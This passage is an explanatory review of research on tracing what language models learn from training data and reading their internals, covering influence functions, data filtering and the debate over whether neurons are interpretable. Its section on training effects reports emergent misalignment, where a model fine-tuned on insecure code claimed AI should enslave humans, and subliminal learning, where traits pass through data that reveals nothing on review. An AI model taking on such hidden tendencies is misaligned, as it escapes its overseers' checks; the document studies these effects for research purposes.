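Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) used the same method in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* to compare facts with arithmetic and algebra. For two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion weights, they ranked 5 million pretraining documents by influence on each of 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions. In the top 500 documents for each question, they found the answers to 55% of the factual questions for the smaller model and 30% for the larger, whose questions were more obscure. They found the answers to two of the mathematical questions for the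 smaller model and none for the larger.

At least some of the missing answers were in the data. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, a partial search found worked steps in documents that ranked below the top 500. Documents that influenced the answer to one question about the slope of a line also tended to influence answers to other slope questions with different numbers, and several of them contained an explanation of the method or code for it. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models had learned procedures from such documents.

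Ruis and colleagues searched only 2.5 billion tokens, however, so the models could instead depend on rare documents that the sample missed. The researchers think this is unlikely for such simple mathematics, and the pattern across questions supports their view, but a larger search could change the conclusion. If they are right, a list of the problems a model has seen will underestimate what it can do.

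### How well the estimates match retraining

The formula assumes that training has reached a single best setting of the weights. Large networks have many settings that work equally well, and developers usually stop training before reaching any of them. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) reports that, in tests on image classifiers, the formula's estimates were fairly accurate for shallow networks but often wrong for deep ones.

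*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) offers a different interpretation, which Grosse and colleagues adopt. Influence functions approximate a small adjustment to the finished model, one that gives extra weight to a passage while keeping everything else nearly the same. In symbols, the adjusted weights minimise

average change in outputs on the training data + ε × loss on the passage + (λ/2) × (distance from the finished weights)²

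where ε is the extra weight on the passage and λ sets the penalty for moving away. This quantity makes sense even when training stopped early. But it doesn't describe a training run without the passage, in which the network might have developed different internal mechanisms. Grosse and colleagues checked their estimates against the small adjustment, and they leave open how well it reflects real training.

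Others have tried retraining on a small scale. Ruis and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight model, which means they trained it further on a small set of examples. Retraining it without influential documents lowered its accuracy more than retraining it without the same number of random documents. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for such methods, reports that removing the top 10 examples for each subject weakened the false facts that the training data had planted in the model. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) describes fully retraining a model after removing up to 0.6% of its training set. Removing the examples picked by the paper's new method did more damage than removing those picked by older methods, but the comparison covered only four generated texts.

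These results show that attribution can find training data that matter. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, tested how many of the responsible documents it finds. They fine-tuned a model with 4 billion weights on invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught each one. In one task, with one document per fact, EK-FAC found 70% of the right documents and another method, TRAK, found about 90%. With 50 documents per fact, EK-FAC found 45% and TRAK less than 10%. TRAK's score fell almost to zero when the data also contained documents that resembled the question but were about something else. A simple search for shared words did well throughout, helped by the distinctive names in the invented facts.

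Yu and colleagues traced part of the failure to the loss. If p is the probability of the correct token, then

gradient of −log p = (1 − p) × gradient of −log[p / (1 − p)]

For a token that the model predicts with 99% probability, the factor 1 − p is 0.01, so the words that state a well-learned fact contribute almost nothing to the usual score. Yu and colleagues switched to the loss on the right-hand side, which lacks this factor, and scored each document by its few most influential tokens. In one test, the share of documents recovered by a simple method rose from 1% to 100%. On an older benchmark scored by retraining, the new loss improved the results of every method they tried, by up to 4.9 times. However, this evidence comes from fine-tuning, and the methods haven't yet had a comparable test on a full pretraining run.

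Even a perfect estimate of each document's influence could mislead. If fifty pages state the same fact, deleting one may change nothing, so each page has an influence close to zero. The model still learned the fact from those pages. To see the effect, an investigator would have to find all fifty and remove them together.

OLMoTrace, a simpler tool that the Allen Institute released in 2025 for its open models, finds stretches of a model's answer that appear word for word in the training data and shows the documents that contain them. It searches trillions of tokens in seconds, so it is far more practical than influence functions for checking whether a striking phrase or a false claim appeared in the data. A match doesn't establish that the document caused the answer, since the model could have composed a common phrase from other sources. The tool can also miss the text that contributed most,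 which may share few words with the answer, as the passage about Hal shows.

### Facts learned in one direction

A model can train on a statement and still fail to answer a question that the statement settles. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned language models on invented facts about people, such as a composer's name followed by the title of a work. The models could supply the title when given the name, but when given the title they were no more likely to produce the right name than a random one.

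Berglund and colleagues found a similar gap for real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. The celebrity result is less clear, because web pages mention the celebrity far more often than the parent and usually put the celebrity first. The experiment with invented people had no such imbalance. The models could reverse a statement that was in the prompt, so they did not lack the logic.

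Using influence functions, Grosse and colleagues found an independent sign of the same problem in pretrained models. A training passage had a significant influence only when phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the completion. When the order was flipped, the influence fell almost to zero. This is probably because the next-token loss doesn't directly reward predicting earlier words from later ones.

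Someone who searches the data for a fact should therefore note how the pages phrase it. Finding "A is the mother of B" makes it plausible that the model can complete that sentence, but the searcher would still need to test whether it can answer a question that starts from B.

### Training that teaches more than the text shows

In other experiments, models learned things that few people would have predicted from reading the data. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes code with security flaws and doesn't warn the user. The model then also behaved badly on subjects unrelated to code. About 20% of its answers to a chosen set of open questions made claims such as that AI should enslave humans, while the original model never gave such answers.

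The insecure code alone did not produce this effect. In a control experiment, the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, and the model trained on them did not turn hostile elsewhere. One explanation is that the first model learned a general tendency to harm the user, which fits its examples as well as a narrow habit of writing bad code does. A reviewer who read all 6,000 examples would have found the flaws in the code but could easily have missed the more general lesson.

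*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) describes a case where reading the data would not reveal what a model had learned from it. The researchers instructed a model to love owls and had it write long lists of numbers. They removed everything except numbers in the required format, then fine-tuned a second copy of the original model on the lists. The second model named the owl as its favourite animal in more than 60% of answers, up from 12%. A tendency toward harmful answers could spread in the same way.

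The effect depended on the two models starting from the same or nearly the same weights. Cloud and colleagues explain this with a mathematical result. When two networks start from the same weights, training one of them for a small step on the other's outputs moves it toward the other, whatever the outputs are about. The lists contained no message about owls that a reader or a different model could decode.

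Both experiments used fine-tuning, which limits what they imply about learning from the web. The datasets were small and uniform, and every example pushed the weights in a similar direction. In pretraining, a page of insecure code is mixed with billions of other pages, including many that discuss security responsibly. A model trained from random weights also doesn't share a starting point with any models that wrote some of its training text. The results apply more directly to post-training, especially when a developer trains a new version of a model on text from an older version with the same base. Reading a post-training dataset carefully doesn't rule out unwanted effects.

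### When missing data mean missing knowledge

Knowing the training data supports firmer conclusions about what a model can't have learned. For example, a model can't work out the exact wording of a novel it has never seen. Cooper and colleagues ran their test on books published in 2025, after Meta finished collecting data for Llama 3.1. Apart from the copyright notice and well-known quotations, none of about 62,000 windows of text from one of these novels had even a 10⁻¹³% chance of the model generating it word for word.

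Leaving a document out of the training data does not always keep its contents out. Cooper and colleagues also tested Microsoft's Phi 4, which did not train on whole copyrighted books. It could still reproduce short stretches of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power* where Coates quotes the King James Bible, a speech by Barack Obama and other famous texts that are all over the web. A researcher has to rule out every source of a piece of information before concluding that a model lacks it.

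O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this for a whole subject in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on data from which they had removed text about dangerous biology. They used a list of technical terms to flag documents, and in one version of the filter they then used a classifier to choose which flagged documents to remove. Because the models were otherwise alike, the researchers could attribute differences to the filtering.

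The filtered models scored close to chance on questions about the removed subject, while O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss in unrelated abilities. A low score could mean that the models had the knowledge but did not use it in their answers. A little fine-tuning should bring back knowledge that is merely hidden, so the researchers fine-tuned the models for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of text about the subject. The filtered models gained the ability much more slowly than models that had trained on everything and then learned to suppress it.

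This is good evidence that the models had not learned most of the material, though it doesn't prove that they learned none of it. The filter could miss documents, and the test questions covered only part of the subject. The models were also small, and a larger one might reconstruct some missing facts from related science that the filter left in. The method works only for subjects that someone thought to remove before training. And when O'Brien and colleagues put the missing information in the prompt, the filtered models could use it, so a model with a search tool may be able to answer questions about a subject left out of its training data.

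## Can what was learned be read from inside the model?

Filtering a subject out of the training data is one way to know what a model lacks. Researchers can also try to find out what it has learned by reading its weights and activations, which is the aim of a field called mechanistic interpretability. For most of its short history, the field has struggled because individual neurons, the obvious parts to read, didn't seem to mean anything.

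### Why single neurons looked unreadable

Language models are transformers, networks that keep a list of several thousand numbers for each token and pass it through dozens of layers. Each layer reads the list and adds to it. One part, called attention, moves information between tokens. The other part is made of neurons. A neuron multiplies the numbers in the list by its own weights, adds up the results and passes the total through a simple function that turns most low values into roughly zero. The result is the neuron's activation. The neuron then scales a fixed pattern of numbers by this activation and adds it to the list.

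A model would be easy to interpret if each neuron stood for one feature, meaning one property of the input, such as being in French. In small open language models, researchers have found a neuron that responds to French text and almost nothing else, but also one that responds to six unrelated phrases. Neurons like the second are called polysemantic. Elhage and colleagues observed in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) that neurons standing for a single feature seemed rare in large language models.

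A well-known polysemantic neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google built in 2014, responded to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Someone who read its activation as "cat" would be wrong whenever a car activated it, and would carry that error into any larger explanation that used the neuron.

### Five features in two dimensions

The leading explanation has been superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting the features overlap. In a small example, a network represents five features with two neurons.

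Two neurons produce two numbers, which give a point on a flat sheet. Draw five arrows of length 1 from the centre, spaced evenly at 72 degrees, and let each arrow stand for a feature. When a feature is active, the two neurons take the values at the tip of its arrow. To read a feature back, the network multiplies the activations by the coordinates of that feature's arrow and adds the results. For arrows of length 1 this gives the cosine of the angle between them:

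| Feature being read, when only feature 1 is active | Angle from feature 1 | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 0° | 1.00 |
| Features 2 and 5 (the neighbours) | 72° | 0.31 |
| Features 3 and 4 | 144° | −0.81 |

Many networks use a function that sets negative readings to zero. The network can also subtract 0.31 from every reading, which clears the two neighbours and leaves 0.69 for the active feature. So two neurons can represent five features, as long as only one is active at a time.

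Suppose features 1 and 3 are active together. Their arrows add up to an arrow of length 0.62 that points exactly in the direction of feature 2. Feature 2 therefore reads 0.62, while features 1 and 3 each read only 0.19, so the strongest reading is for a feature that is not active. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* gives the example of activating "dog" and "heart" together, which the network may treat as "apple".

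How much this matters depends on how often features are active together. If each feature is active 1% of the time, independently of the others, then when one is active, there is about a 4% chance that at least one other is too. If each is active 30% of the time, that chance rises to 76%, and the scheme is useless. Most of the properties that matter in text are rare. Few sentences are about both Anglican bishops and password cracking, so a network could give these subjects overlapping directions without causing many errors. A real model also has many more dimensions. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016, far below the 0.31 of the pentagon.

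In the pentagon, the first neuron responds positively to features 1, 2 and 5, so it would look polysemantic to anyone who examined it alone. But a neuron can also be polysemantic without superposition. If two neurons represent only two features, one pointing along (0.71, 0.71) and the other along (−0.71, 0.71), the second neuron responds equally to both, but the features don't interfere because their arrows are at right angles. Polysemantic neurons are therefore not by themselves evidence of superposition, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, points out. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) adds that nobody has measured how much of the polysemanticity in a trained model comes from superposition.

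Networks use superposition when they are compressed enough. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) compares a wide "teacher" network, whose neurons are rarely active, with a "student" that has an eighth as many neurons. Each teacher neuron's role was concentrated in about 20 student neurons, and each student neuron drew 80% of its role from about 150 teacher neurons, close to the 160 expected from the compression. This pattern is what we would expect from superposition, but the experiment was designed to compress one network into another, so it doesn't show how far a large language model trained in the ordinary way has to do the same.

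### Sparse autoencoders

If features overlap, then a researcher has to pull them apart before reading them. The standard tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on the activations of the first. It rewrites each list of activations as a much longer list of features, nearly all of them zero, and then tries to rebuild the original from that longer list. For activations x, feature strengths f and rebuilt activations x̂:

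loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on the total strength of the features, which cannot be negative, and λ sets how heavily it counts. (Later versions often drop the penalty and simply keep the few strongest features.)

In the pentagon, the penalty decides between descriptions that fit equally well. If the activations sit at the tip of arrow 1, the autoencoder can rebuild them exactly with feature 1 at strength 1, or with features 2 and 5 each at strength 1.62, because their sideways parts cancel. The penalty is λ for the first description and 3.24λ for the second, so training favours the first. But when features 1 and 3 really are active together, each at strength 1, the correct description has a penalty of 2λ, while feature 2 alone, at strength 0.62, rebuilds the same point with a penalty of 0.62λ. The autoencoder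 will then report feature 2, which isn't there. The simplest description is likely to be the true one only when features are seldom active together.

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used the method on a tiny transformer with one layer of 512 neurons. They studied one set of 4,096 features in detail. Many, such as those for Arabic script and DNA sequences, were far easier to describe than the neurons.

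In 2024 Anthropic scaled this up to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. Its researchers trained three autoencoders on activations from the middle of the model, the largest with about 34 million features. One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to photographs of it, although the autoencoder had been trained only on text. When the researchers held that feature at ten times its normal maximum, Claude described itself as the bridge. Other features responded to security flaws in code, flattery and deception. Changing a feature could change the model's behaviour, so at least some of the features play a part in producing its output.

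The list of features was far from complete. On average, fewer than 300 features were active for each token, and rebuilding the model's activations from them left up to 35% of the variation unexplained. About 65% of the features in the largest autoencoder never became active. Claude could name every borough of London, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them. The features were therefore not a reliable inventory of what Claude knew, because it could know something for which no feature had been found.

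### Attribution graphs

A list of features also leaves out how they work together. In 2025 Emmanuel Ameisen, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced attribution graphs, diagrams of how features lead from a prompt to the next token. They built the graphs with transcoders, which are related to sparse autoencoders. A transcoder is trained to predict the output of a layer's neurons from their input, using a few active features.

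To make a graph, the researchers first run the model on one prompt and replace its neurons with transcoder features. They add a correction wherever the replacement differs from the original, so that the final output is the same. They also freeze the attention patterns, which determine how information moves between tokens. With these fixed, each feature directly adds to a later one an amount equal to its own strength times the weight that connects them. A program calculates all these effects and deletes the features that contribute little to the answer. People then group similar features, label them, and test the result by changing the features in the original model.

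Researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph had a path from "Dallas" to features for Texas, and from there to "Austin", so the model seemed to identify the state first. When they replaced the Texas features with features for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". Testing the model's outputs could not have settled this, because "Austin" is the right answer whether the model identifies Texas first or has stored a direct link between Dallas and Austin.

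The researchers report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even the successes captured only a small part of what the model was doing. When they left out the corrections for computation that the features missed, the transcoder version of a smaller test model chose the same most likely token as the original only about half the time. Because the researchers freeze attention, a graph can't explain why the model attended to one word and ignored another, which is the interesting part for some prompts. A graph also describes only one prompt, and the model may not take the same route for another city, or for the same question in different words.

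### Trouble with the features

By 2025 the enthusiasm had faded. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* recalls that features that had seemed precise turned out to be vague. A feature labelled "God" might respond to anything awe-inspiring, or to text with no religious connection.

Researchers usually grade features automatically. One language model reads passages in which a feature is active and writes a description, and then a language model uses that description to try to pick out new passages where the feature is active. When researchers applied this procedure to Pythia models and to copies with random weights, the average scores were similar. A random network has learned nothing, so a high average score isn't evidence of what a model has learned. One possible explanation for the similar scores is that the superposition is already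 in the text fed to the network, and random layers mostly preserve it. Some features of the trained models clearly did come from learning, but the usual averages didn't distinguish them from the rest.

Secondly, the features depend on chance. An autoencoder's training starts from random numbers. Paulo and Belrose (2025) repeated the training with the same data but different starting numbers. With 131,000 features on part of Llama 3 8B, only about 30% of the features were the same in both runs. An older type of autoencoder was more consistent than the newer type most people had moved to. Both runs may have found real properties of the model, just as two people can divide a map of Europe into different regions without either being wrong. If so, the features are one useful way of dividing up the activations rather than the definitive list of what the model learned.

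Finally, simpler tools often did better than sparse autoencoders. A team at Google DeepMind (2025) tried to detect harmful requests from a model's activations. A probe, the kind of small classifier that Gekhman and colleagues used to find hidden facts, was nearly perfect when trained directly on the activations, even for kinds of request that it hadn't seen. Probes trained on autoencoder features did worse, mainly on those unfamiliar requests. The team responded by giving sparse autoencoders a lower priority in its research. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on two of Google's Gemma models. Asking in the prompt was the best way to make a model write about a chosen concept. One of the best ways to detect a concept was to subtract the average activations without it from the average with it. Autoencoders weren't competitive at either task.

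Probes and averages need examples of a concept, so they work only for concepts that someone has already thought of. An autoencoder is supposed to find features that nobody thought to look for, and a comparison on known concepts doesn't measure that. It does measure whether the features are accurate, though, and a list of unexpected features is hard to use if it is inaccurate.

Christopher Potts, a Stanford linguist and co-author of *AxBench*, has also made the complaint in a rap, *Methodological disaster zone*. He mocks the field for scaling back its claims and renaming its method: "So they transcode the game, it's the same." He favors causal methods, which intervene in a model and observe the result. He has a point about the name, since a transcoder also uses a sparse list of features and is open to many of the same doubts.

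### The cat-and-car neuron, reread

All this work assumed that researchers could learn little from the neurons themselves. Nick Cammarata, a co-author of the 2020 paper that made the cat-and-car neuron famous, had helped establish that view, but he withdrew it in October 2026. He now works at Goodfire, an interpretability company. His essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published on 15 October and revised on 30 October, argues that researchers misread the early evidence and that most neurons can be understood directly.

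He went back to the old grid of images to look for a single thing the neuron might be responding to, and concluded that it was a V shape. A cat's face is pointed, and so is the front of a car seen at an angle. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, the neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, while round shapes inhibit it. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that it ignores the face of a dobermann and the shell of a snail. The revision of 30 October clarified that the neuron does still detect cats and cars, which have the V in common.

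The other images matter more than the V, because with some ingenuity people can find a common property in almost any set of things. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* illustrates the idea with an imaginary neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles and insulin, which are all made or grown in Italy. The Italian connection would be a real discovery if the neuron also responded to other Italian products and did not respond to Japanese sports cars. Otherwise, "Italy" would just be a clever guess about five items. The V explanation has passed some checks of this sort, but it is harder to say how much checking is enough, for this or any other method of reading a network.

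The essay gives a broader explanation for neurons whose inputs look unrelated. As training goes on, a neuron branches out from what it already detects, which Cammarata calls recursive generalization. One neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last would call the neuron polysemantic. But each step in recursive generalization has a reason, which a researcher can hope to find. In superposition, a network puts unrelated things together because they rarely occur at the same time, so the combination could have been almost anything.

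The idea that the observer might be the one who is confused isn't new. A commenter on an earlier Alignment Forum post, *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, imagined a researcher who knows little physics looking at a direction that tracks the entropy of a system. The direction has one meaning, but the researcher would see a jumble. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi, quotes a similar example from Cammarata's essay. A neuron in a frontier language model responded mostly to "pr", but also to Bengali text and to strings of random-looking characters in web addresses. When Cammarata decoded the strings, he found they contained words with "pr".

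Cammarata and his colleagues had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1. He now blames problems in the architecture, made worse by weak tools for looking at neurons. He reports that 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret with architectural improvements that later became standard, and with no change in the model's size or training data. If that holds up, much of the difficulty in interpreting the model on which the field was founded came from its bad design rather than from a limit on the number of neurons.

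Superposition may still have some role in the same network. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to its early layers and split some polysemantic neurons into cleaner features. It also found detectors for curves at angles that no single neuron seemed to cover. This suggests that reading neurons one at a time would have missed something, but it doesn't refute the essay, because an autoencoder can recover sensible features without superposition.

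### Neuron poles and the 90% figure

In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model from Alibaba, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of neuron "poles" have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. The 90% figure is the essay's most widely shared number.

Neurons in recent models have poles because each one does two calculations. One acts as a gate and the other sets a signed amount. In simplified form:

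what the neuron adds = gate(a) × b × w

Here a and b are two different weighted sums of the input, and w is the neuron's fixed pattern. When a is well below zero, the gate is nearly zero and the neuron adds almost nothing. When a is 3, the gate is about 2.9, so the neuron adds about 5.7 times w if b is 2, and about −5.7 times w if b is −2. These two outputs, the neuron's positive and negative poles, push the model in opposite directions, and quite different inputs can produce them.

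Counting poles gives a higher figure than counting whole neurons would. If 90% of poles have one main job and the two poles of a neuron were independent, only 81% of neurons would have one main job at both. A neuron with one job at its positive pole and an unrelated one at its negative pole also counts as two successes, though in the older usage it would be polysemantic. There may be good reasons to count poles separately, since the network processes them differently.

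The 90% is not directly comparable with the 1.7% reported in 2023, when Cammarata was at OpenAI, though many reports set the two side by side. The 2023 project looked at the 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller model. GPT-4 wrote a short explanation of each neuron from examples, then used it to predict the neuron's activations on other text. For 1.7% of the neurons, the predictions scored above 0.7, where 1 is a perfect match. A neuron could fail because it was incoherent, because GPT-4 explained a coherent neuron poorly, or because GPT-4 predicted badly from a correct explanation. The model, the explainer, the unit counted and the standard for success have all changed since. Mowshowitz also says on thezvi that the jump was not like for like.

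A fairer comparison uses the old model, GPT-2 XL, again. Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata, using modern AI tools, now judges that about 70% of a random sample of 500 of its neurons have one main meaning. The difficulty is deciding what counts as "one main meaning", since the sampling error is only about four percentage points either way.

An older result shows how much the answer depends on the test. *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)* reports that people could quickly find a clear hypothesis for 35% of the neurons in ordinary language models. Changing the function inside each neuron raised that to 60%, possibly by making other features harder to see.

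| Model | What counted as a success | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary language models, SoLU research | a person quickly finds a clear hypothesis for a neuron | 35% |
| Models with the SoLU change | the same | 60% |
| GPT-2 XL, 2023 | a written explanation predicts a neuron's activations well | 1.7% |
| GPT-2 XL, 2026 | a neuron has one main meaning | about 70% |
| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | a neuron pole has one main job | about 90% |

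The table is better evidence about the tests than about the models. A reader who saw only the second and third rows could conclude that neurons became much harder to read after 2022.

### Later work on neurons

On 10 November, Goodfire published the technical companion promised in the essay. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) argue that neurons are sparse, can be described concisely and behave predictably. They look at both the text that activates a neuron and what the neuron does in the circuits around it, and sort those uses into "modes". Some neurons have one mode, some have mostly one, and some have several. AI agents write the descriptions, and the researchers test whether a description can predict when the neuron will fire and whether someone can use it to write new text that activates the neuron. These tests are stricter than judging whether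 a set of examples seems to belong together.

One neuron responds mainly to Colorado but, in rare cases, to "tornado". The words have little to do with each other in meaning, but both end in "ado". The neuron could be described loosely as having one main function and a minor second one, or strictly as polysemantic, meaning that it responds to unrelated things. Anyone who labelled it "Colorado" would fail to predict its response to "tornado".

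*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), written during a fellowship programme at Anthropic, looks at what neurons add to a model's output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for two seemingly unrelated subjects, password cracking and the Bible. In both cases it contributes the word "John", for the cracking tool John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatic description of the inputs that activate the neuron doesn't mention John. The neuron uses only its negative pole, so someone who looked only at its positive pattern would also miss the word.

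Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, which they tested by moving outputs from one layer to another. A neuron could still be polysemantic in the old sense, adding one concept in one case and an unrelated one in another, because the first result only covers concepts added at once. But those are the ones that matter for following a single answer through the model.

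Facts were spread across many neurons. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before the model got a fact wrong, although most of those neurons represented something related to the fact. An auditor therefore couldn't look up a given fact in a single neuron, and would have to find a group of neurons and work out how they combine.

If neurons are readable after all, some of the features that autoencoders and transcoders find may just be neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) found that many transcoder features were essentially single neurons, but it also reports a counterexample. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", one layer activates three polysemantic neurons and none dedicated to red. The transcoder produced clean features for "red" by mixing two to four neurons. This is one word in one model, and the paper treats the result as preliminary,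 but it suggests that neurons alone won't be enough in every case.

### How much the neurons settle

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, he thinks that it defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. The definition, "one main job, often with small related offshoots", is the weakest part of Cammarata's case. Whoever judges a neuron decides which offshoots are related, and the theory of recursive generalization gives them a reason to be lenient. The companion paper's predictive tests are the right response, because a loose description should predict badly.

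Staff at OpenAI were much more excited, and one called it a possible major moment in scientific history. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported that OpenAI had by then been discussing acquiring Goodfire or partnering with it. The praise may still be sincere, but those discussions are a reason to give more weight to people who have checked the neurons.

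Cammarata, more careful than some of his admirers, calls the essay a working hypothesis. Head Topics notes that its percentages depend on the thresholds chosen and that it hasn't been through peer review. He is confident that researchers can begin ordinary science on the neurons, and that it goes better than most people expect. He also expects each explained neuron to make the others easier to explain, as in a crossword. He suggests this might be most of what interpretability needs, but calls that idea highly speculative.

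Describing every neuron would still leave the connections between them unexplained. Head Topics attributes this objection to Nanda, who says that researchers have to understand how neurons combine into circuits. In Hindustan Times, he gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects, which could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one for socks. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons, which form more than a trillion possible pairs. Nobody will inspect them all, though most never interact in any way that matters. Cammarata would reply that a concept like deception is probably built from many narrower parts, and that mapping the whole network first may be easier than searching for one such concept among unidentified neurons.

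The size of the remainder is also a problem. In a model with 1.6 million neurons, each with two poles, the 2 to 4% that nobody understands yet would come to between 65,000 and 130,000 poles. These could be harmless fragments, but they could also include the ones that become active only in unusual situations, because researchers have few examples from which to work out what a rarely active neuron does.

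## How would we know that a reading of the internals is right?

If a neuron responds to both cats and cars, the label "cat" will seem right until someone tests it on a picture of a car. Any reading of a network's internals can fail this way, so it matters which mistakes a given test would have caught.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, sort the evidence into three levels, which they take from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. An association is a pattern that researchers observe without changing the network. In an intervention, they change something inside it and record the average effect over many prompts. A counterfactual is about a single prompt, and what the model would have done with it if some activation had been different. Their main example is refusal, when a chatbot turns down a harmful request:

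| Level | Question | What a positive result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do these activations predict whether the model refuses? | Refusal can be read from this layer | Whether this layer produces the refusal |
| Intervention | Does changing them change how often the model refuses? | Changes here affect refusal on the tested prompts | Whether this is the only mechanism, and whether it works on new kinds of prompt |
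| Counterfactual | Would a certain change have made the model refuse this prompt? | The change would have worked on this prompt | Whether it would work on others |

The difference between the last two levels is easy to miss. Suppose a model refuses 40 of 100 harmful prompts, and 70 after researchers change some activations. The change may have turned 30 harmful answers into refusals and left the original 40 refusals as they were. Or it may have turned all 60 harmful answers into refusals and 30 of the 40 refusals into harmful answers. The average effect is the same in both cases, but the chance that the change would have prevented a particular harmful answer is 50% in the first and 100% in the second.

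Interpretability researchers can run the same prompt again with one activation changed, whereas a doctor can't go back and see how the same patient would have done without a drug. The researchers still have to decide what else to hold fixed, such as the attention patterns, and the answer can depend on that choice.

Interpretability papers often claim more than their methods can show. Joshi and colleagues had a language model grade 186 claims from 50 of these papers, and about 53% could be read as overclaiming. Typically, researchers had changed some activations and then wrote that a component "encodes" something, or that they had found "the circuit". Seven language models repeated the grading and agreed only moderately, and a more lenient reading of conventional phrases lowers the figure to 47%. Many researchers probably write "encodes" when they mean "can be read from", but readers outside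 the field wouldn't know that.

### What a successful probe shows

Probes are a common source of evidence at the level of association. Suppose a probe uses a model's activations to classify each word as a noun, a verb or something else, and is right 97% of the time. The model may have learned the parts of speech, or the probe may have learned from its thousands of labelled training sentences that "cat" is a noun, since the activations also carry the identity of each word.

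Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to check. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag from the same set of 45 parts of speech, so that "cat" might always count as a preposition. The model can't have learned these tags, so a probe can predict them only by memorising which word has which tag. They then calculated

selectivity = accuracy on the real tags − accuracy on the random tags

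They tested several probes on ELMo, an early language model:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (weighted sums of the activations) | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small neural network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three score about equally well on the real tags, but the probe with 1,000 hidden units could memorise almost any set of tags, so its 97.3% is weak evidence about ELMo. The control also affected the comparison between layers. The linear probe scored slightly higher on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The probe may have scored higher on the first layer just because that layer makes it easier to tell which word is present.

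Low selectivity, meaning a small gap between a probe's scores on real and random tags, doesn't always discredit the probe. *Understanding AI from the Inside* still presents control tasks as the standard baseline, but *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a method that scored 74.5% on random tags, only about 20 points below its score on real ones. That made it the least selective probe in the comparison, though another test in the same paper suggested the opposite conclusion. Activations contain the identity of the word, which is all a probe needs to look up a memorised tag, so the control is wrong to assume that they contain nothing that helps with random tags.

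Scores can also be high because of patterns in the labels. In *LLMs Explain't*, Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026) predicted the properties of everyday things from a model's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words at its input. On one dataset they scored 0.25, where the method's ceiling was 0.27. When they replaced the correct categories with random ones, so that a dog might count as a vegetable, but left all the other properties in place, the score fell only to 0.23. When they shuffled all the properties, it fell to 0.10. So the embeddings did contain real information, but the method could score 0.10 without it.

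A failed probe is ambiguous too, because the information may not be in the text. In *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language from Textual Corpora*, Cheng and Cotterell (2026) prove an upper limit on how often any method can recover a speaker's intended meaning from the words alone. They give Wittgenstein's example of a builder who shouts "Slab!" and means "Bring me the stone slab". The limit depends on how much the situation adds to the words, so it applies even to a perfect model with unlimited text.

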